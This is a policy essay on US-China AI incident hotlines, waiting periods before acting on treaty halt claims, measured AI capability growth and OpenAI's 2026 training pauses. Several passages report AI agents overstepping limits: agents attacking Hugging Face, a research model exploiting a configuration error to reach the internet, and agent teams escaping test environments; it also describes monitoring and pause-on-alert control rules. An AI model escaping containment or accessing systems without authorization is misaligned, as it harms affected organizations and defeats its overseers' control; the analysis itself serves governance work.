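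At their summit, which ended on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government referred to "AI incidents" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

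Neither text defines an incident or obliges a government to report one within a set time, and these omissions matter more than the difference in names. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such exchanges could help them agree in advance on the tests for a capability trigger.

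Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. The commitment was not in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It remains unclear whether officials held a separate session of the new dialogue in November, or whether the dialogue has started to operate.

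### What might count as an incident

Analysts expect the channel to deal mainly with accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that governments might report an autonomous agent that gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more reports, including some about intrusions that did no damage, while Chan's would reserve the channel for emergencies but might delay a warning until the harm had occurred.

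Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, counted both deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents during research as incidents. She thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Many American officials might regard the theft of a model as a crime to investigate, and would be reluctant to tell the suspected thief what they knew.

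The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. It runs day and night and carries the notifications that arms control treaties require. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that even short messages in a fixed format could push the United States and China to settle technical and organizational questions. She says the model's main weakness is that a government knows what its own missiles are doing, but private companies build the leading AI systems. The United States regulates these companies lightly, and some of the recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them.

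Triolo likewise thought that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, an American official might unknowingly give China a wrong answer. The draft agreement's five-day deadline would also be harder to meet, since a government might spend most of that time getting facts from a company.

### How an accident warning differs from a halt claim

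A government that warns of an accident is usually describing its own country's systems. If an American agent escapes into a Chinese network, Washington wants Beijing to believe that nobody ordered an attack, and Beijing wants to know what it is facing. Both gain from a quick message, even if it is incomplete. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, officials could use it to say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last option would let a government send a warning before it knew what had happened.

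A halt claim concerns the other country's systems, so the claimant has to rely on intelligence or outside tests. The claimant accuses the recipient of reaching a forbidden level and expects it to stop training, which gives the recipient a reason to dispute the claim even if it is true. A message sent within the hour would help little unless its evidence was good, and a mistaken one could start a countdown to sanctions or sabotage. The incident channel has none of the steps a halt claim would need, such as a deadline for an answer, access to a model or a way to settle a disagreement.

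The distinction is less clear when the victim notices an intrusion first. China might ask whether an agent in its network came from an American company. That is closer to a request for clarification under Article XI than to a warning, but China would not be accusing the United States of breaking a treaty. A government could also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. The victim would have to judge that claim by what followed, such as whether the intrusion stopped and whether the other side shared its logs.

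If the two countries later agreed on a capability trigger, an accident report could become evidence for a halt claim. For example, a report that an agent had broken into a well-defended network would reveal something about the underlying model's capabilities. A government that expected a halt claim in response might delay its warning or leave out the most informative details. To prevent this, the parties could agree that accident reports may not serve as grounds for a halt claim. The recipient could still use what it had learned to look for other evidence.

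## What a waiting period costs when AI capability changes within months

The draft superintelligence agreement would let training continue during the five days an accused government has to answer a concern. The risk of waiting depends on how fast models improve, what the parties can find out in the meantime, and whether training stops while they investigate.

### The race-ahead objection

Suppose the United States believes that a Chinese company has crossed a capability trigger. It gives notice and waits 30 days before imposing sanctions, as the treaty requires, while the company keeps training its model. If the United States was right, the model is more capable after the 30 days, the company may have copied it to other sites, and its staff may be using it to build the next one. The United States is then worse off than if it had ignored the procedure. Both governments can foresee this, so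 the waiting period restrains only a state that intends to comply with the treaty.

A standstill would stop the company from gaining in this way, but it would give the country that is behind a reason to make false claims. Finke assumes, from existing trends, that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If only the leader had to stop, seven unfounded claims, each causing a 30-day freeze, would use up that lead even if all of them were rejected.

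Politicians and executives often made the race argument in 2026, though against slowdowns in general rather than waiting periods. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He added that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that the country should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Taken literally, Huang's argument does not depend on a rival, so it would still apply after a verified Chinese halt.

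David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, came closest to raising the worry about false claims. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down together. Sacks said this smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that an early leader wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. He suspected the leader of bad faith, whereas under a halt treaty the greater risk is bad faith by the country that is behind, but in both cases a safety claim is used to gain an advantage in the race.

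Supporters of a halt accept much of the objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei also thought that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. Some supporters expect danger soon, which is another argument against long waits. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls fears of a disaster that soon an outlier, even among people who worry about extreme risks. But if one did happen within six months,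 a year's notice would not yet have expired.

### How much models improve during a wait

The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In mid-2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, using an 80 per cent success rate, and Anthropic both estimated a doubling time of about four months, or roughly 122 days. If the trend holds, a wait of D days multiplies the time horizon by 2^(D/T), where T is the doubling time in days.

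| Wait | A comparable period | Growth if doubling takes 122 days | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | Clarification under the draft agreement | 1.03 times | 1.04 times |
| 30 days | Countdown to UN sanctions on Iran | 1.19 times | 1.26 times |
| 60 days | American ultimatum over the INF Treaty | 1.41 times | 1.60 times |
| 90 days | Notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.67 times | 2.02 times |
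| 183 days | Notice under the INF Treaty | 2.83 times | 4.16 times |
| 365 days | Withdrawal notice under the draft agreement | 8.0 times | 17.2 times |

At the slower rate, if the best models can do 10-hour tasks today, their successors will be able to do 12-hour tasks after a month and 80-hour tasks after a year. On either estimate, a five-day wait does very little harm, but the arms control periods of six months and a year look reckless.

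The table is less exact than it appears. METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned in August 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's tasks at the time. A trigger based on a month of skilled work, about 170 hours, would be far beyond that limit. The task set METR introduced in January included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

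METR added much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour warning describes the older set of tasks. The update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. The report itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

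METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about 147 days of progress at a 122-day doubling time. An honest analyst could therefore announce that a model had crossed a trigger nearly five months too early, an error much larger than the progress a rival could make during a 30-day wait.

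Past growth may also have been easier than future growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, but that outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

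### One rival's gain

What a particular rival gains in a given month can differ from the general trend. A company may finish a large training run on the third day of the wait, or spend the whole month fixing a fault.

METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the acceleration to unreleased models, so outsiders could not have seen all of it. A rival that improved at twice the general rate would gain as much in 30 days as the table shows for 60.

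The evidence from OpenAI allows for slower growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. These figures are compatible with a doubling time of 122 days, which would have multiplied that length by about 3.4, but they do not confirm it.

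Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can do. Naam points out that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, waiting is less dangerous than the table suggests. However, a treaty would probably define its trigger by test results, so a rival could still cross it on schedule even if its model was less useful in practice.

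### How long it took to establish facts in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI took until 20 July, about a week, to link them to the attack, although it had its own records to search. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Independent reports followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

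The Australian government learned of its breach even later, on 10 September, 84 days after it happened on 18 June. The dates do not show how much of that time was spent investigating and how much was spent deciding to tell anyone. By 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so many others had also been waiting for news about their own systems.

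A finding about capability can take longer than a finding about a break-in. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. They published on 5 November. After 11 weeks of work, METR's overall estimate of the speed-up still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had also removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, saying it could help competitors.

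The report did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic had invited the investigators in, whereas a government accused by its rival would have less reason to help and at least as much to hide.

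Most halt claims would involve a narrower question than METR's. Testers with access to the model might answer it well within a 30-day wait, but a claimant without access may learn nothing in that time.

### When waiting pays

A simple condition brings the two costs together. Let p be the chance that the halt claim is right, and q the chance that the wait exposes the error if it is wrong. W is the cost of acting on a wrong claim. If the claim is right, each day of delay costs c, the wait lasts D days, and a standstill prevents a share s of the harm. Waiting is then worthwhile if

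(1 − p) · q · W > p · (1 − s) · c · D

The left side is the expected benefit of catching errors in time, and the right side is the expected harm from letting a dangerous run continue. With the invented values p = 0.8, q = 0.5, W = 100 and c = 1, a 30-day wait has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 and an expected harm of 0.8 × 30 = 24, so the claimant should not wait. A standstill that prevents three-quarters of the harm reduces it to 6, which makes waiting the better choice. The table shows other values, also invented.

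| Case | Saving | Cost | Does waiting pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days, no standstill | 10 | 24 | No |
| 30 days, standstill with s = 0.75 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 days, no standstill, q only 0.1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 5 days, standstill with s = 0.75, q only 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 30 days before mild sanctions (W = 10), standstill with s = 0.75 | 1 | 6 | No |
| 30 days before a military strike (W = 1,000), no standstill | 100 | 24 | Yes |

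A short wait can fail for the same reason as a long one if five days is too little time to learn anything. The right length also depends on the measure. With these numbers, a government should wait before bombing a data centre, even if training continues, but it need not wait before imposing sanctions it can lift the following week.

The case for waiting also depends on p, the probability that the claim is right. For 30 days without a standstill, and with W back at 100, waiting is worthwhile only if p is below 0.625. A government that has misread its intelligence will usually overestimate p, and so conclude that it should act when it most needs to wait. Drafters therefore have a reason to fix the waiting period in the treaty, when nobody is making a claim, rather than leave each claimant to do the calculation.

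The condition treats every day of delay as equally harmful. If the daily harm instead grew in step with the time horizon, doubling every 122 days, the harm from a 30-day wait would rise from 24 to about 26, and the harm from a year's wait would more than triple. The condition also assumes that a warning does not make the measure less effective. If the target can copy its model elsewhere on the first day, most of the loss comes at once, and a shorter wait barely reduces it.

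A standstill also harms a company that did nothing wrong, by an amount k per day. In the 30-day example with a standstill, the expected saving falls from 10 to 10 − 6k, so waiting is still worthwhile if k is below about 0.67, or two-thirds of the daily harm from a dangerous run. This condition can help drafters choose a waiting period for honest mistakes. A claimant acting in bad faith wants to cause the harm to the company, so drafters need other protections against bad-faith claims.

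### What a standstill would have to stop

A standstill only helps if the claimant can see that training has stopped. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. The inspectors would need continuing physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips. Finke mentions proposals under which states would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. States could use the keys to begin a standstill within hours, without the accused side's consent. But the arrangement would also let a rival shut down the other country's AI industry, which few governments would accept.

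Stopping the disputed run may not prevent three-quarters of the harm. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research. If the accused company can still use its existing models to write code and plan experiments, it can prepare its next run while the current one is paused. A stricter standstill would also cover internal use of the company's most capable models, but it would be harder to check and would do more damage if the claim was wrong.

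Drafters could deter false claims by making the standstill bind both sides. A country that is seven months behind would not narrow the gap if its own leading developers had to stop for the same 30 days. The rule is not perfectly fair, since a claimant could time its claim for a gap between its own large runs, and an honest claimant would have to stop its developers too. But it would remove most of the advantage from the seven-claim tactic, and a government's willingness to stop its own companies would be some evidence that it believed its claim.

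### Short deadlines, automatic stops and acting first

Short deadlines cause little delay, as the growth table shows, but they limit what anyone can learn. Five days should be enough for a government to confirm that a run exists, name the site and let testers in. Five days would not have been enough for OpenAI to trace its own agents in July. A treaty could set a five-day deadline for access and a longer one for the finding, provided training stops in between.

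An automatic default to pause puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to continue. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its own staff in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring system sends a top-priority alert when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covers.

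The rule works at that speed because the same people can examine the records, stop the activity and restart it. An accused government would find it harder to get its training restarted. A treaty would need a default in each direction, unlike the Iran deal, whose sanctions default worked in only one. For example, training might stop on the fifth day unless testers had received access, and resume on the thirty-fifth unless they had confirmed the claim. The accused side would then lose by refusing access, and the claimant could not prolong the freeze by dragging out the argument. The parties would still have to agree beforehand on who counts as a tester.

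Acting first and reviewing afterwards, like explaining afterwards, suits only measures that are easy to reverse. OpenAI took this approach with its own models after the Hugging Face attack. It immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. W is largest for sabotage and military strikes, so the case for waiting is strong there even when the standstill is weak.

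### The pauses OpenAI accepted in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best available evidence of how long a leading developer will stop. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that only some aspects of training had stopped. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

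The next pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use of them on 1 October without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the security tests, teams of agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI used the pause to find and repair faults, which would also be the purpose of a treaty standstill.

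If the time horizon doubles every 122 days, it grows by about 6 per cent during an 11-day pause and 8 per cent during a 14-day pause. OpenAI accepted that much delay in August without making its pause conditional on competitors pausing too. This is evidence against the most extreme version of the race argument, that no leading developer can risk stopping while others continue.

It is weaker evidence for a treaty. OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, and Sacks pointed out that AI companies also face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again. A 30-day standstill would last more than twice as long as either pause, would begin with a rival's accusation, and would end only when somebody outside the company was satisfied. OpenAI has little experience of having to satisfy outsiders. When METR and the research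 group Redwood Research reported weaknesses in its internal systems in October, OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.
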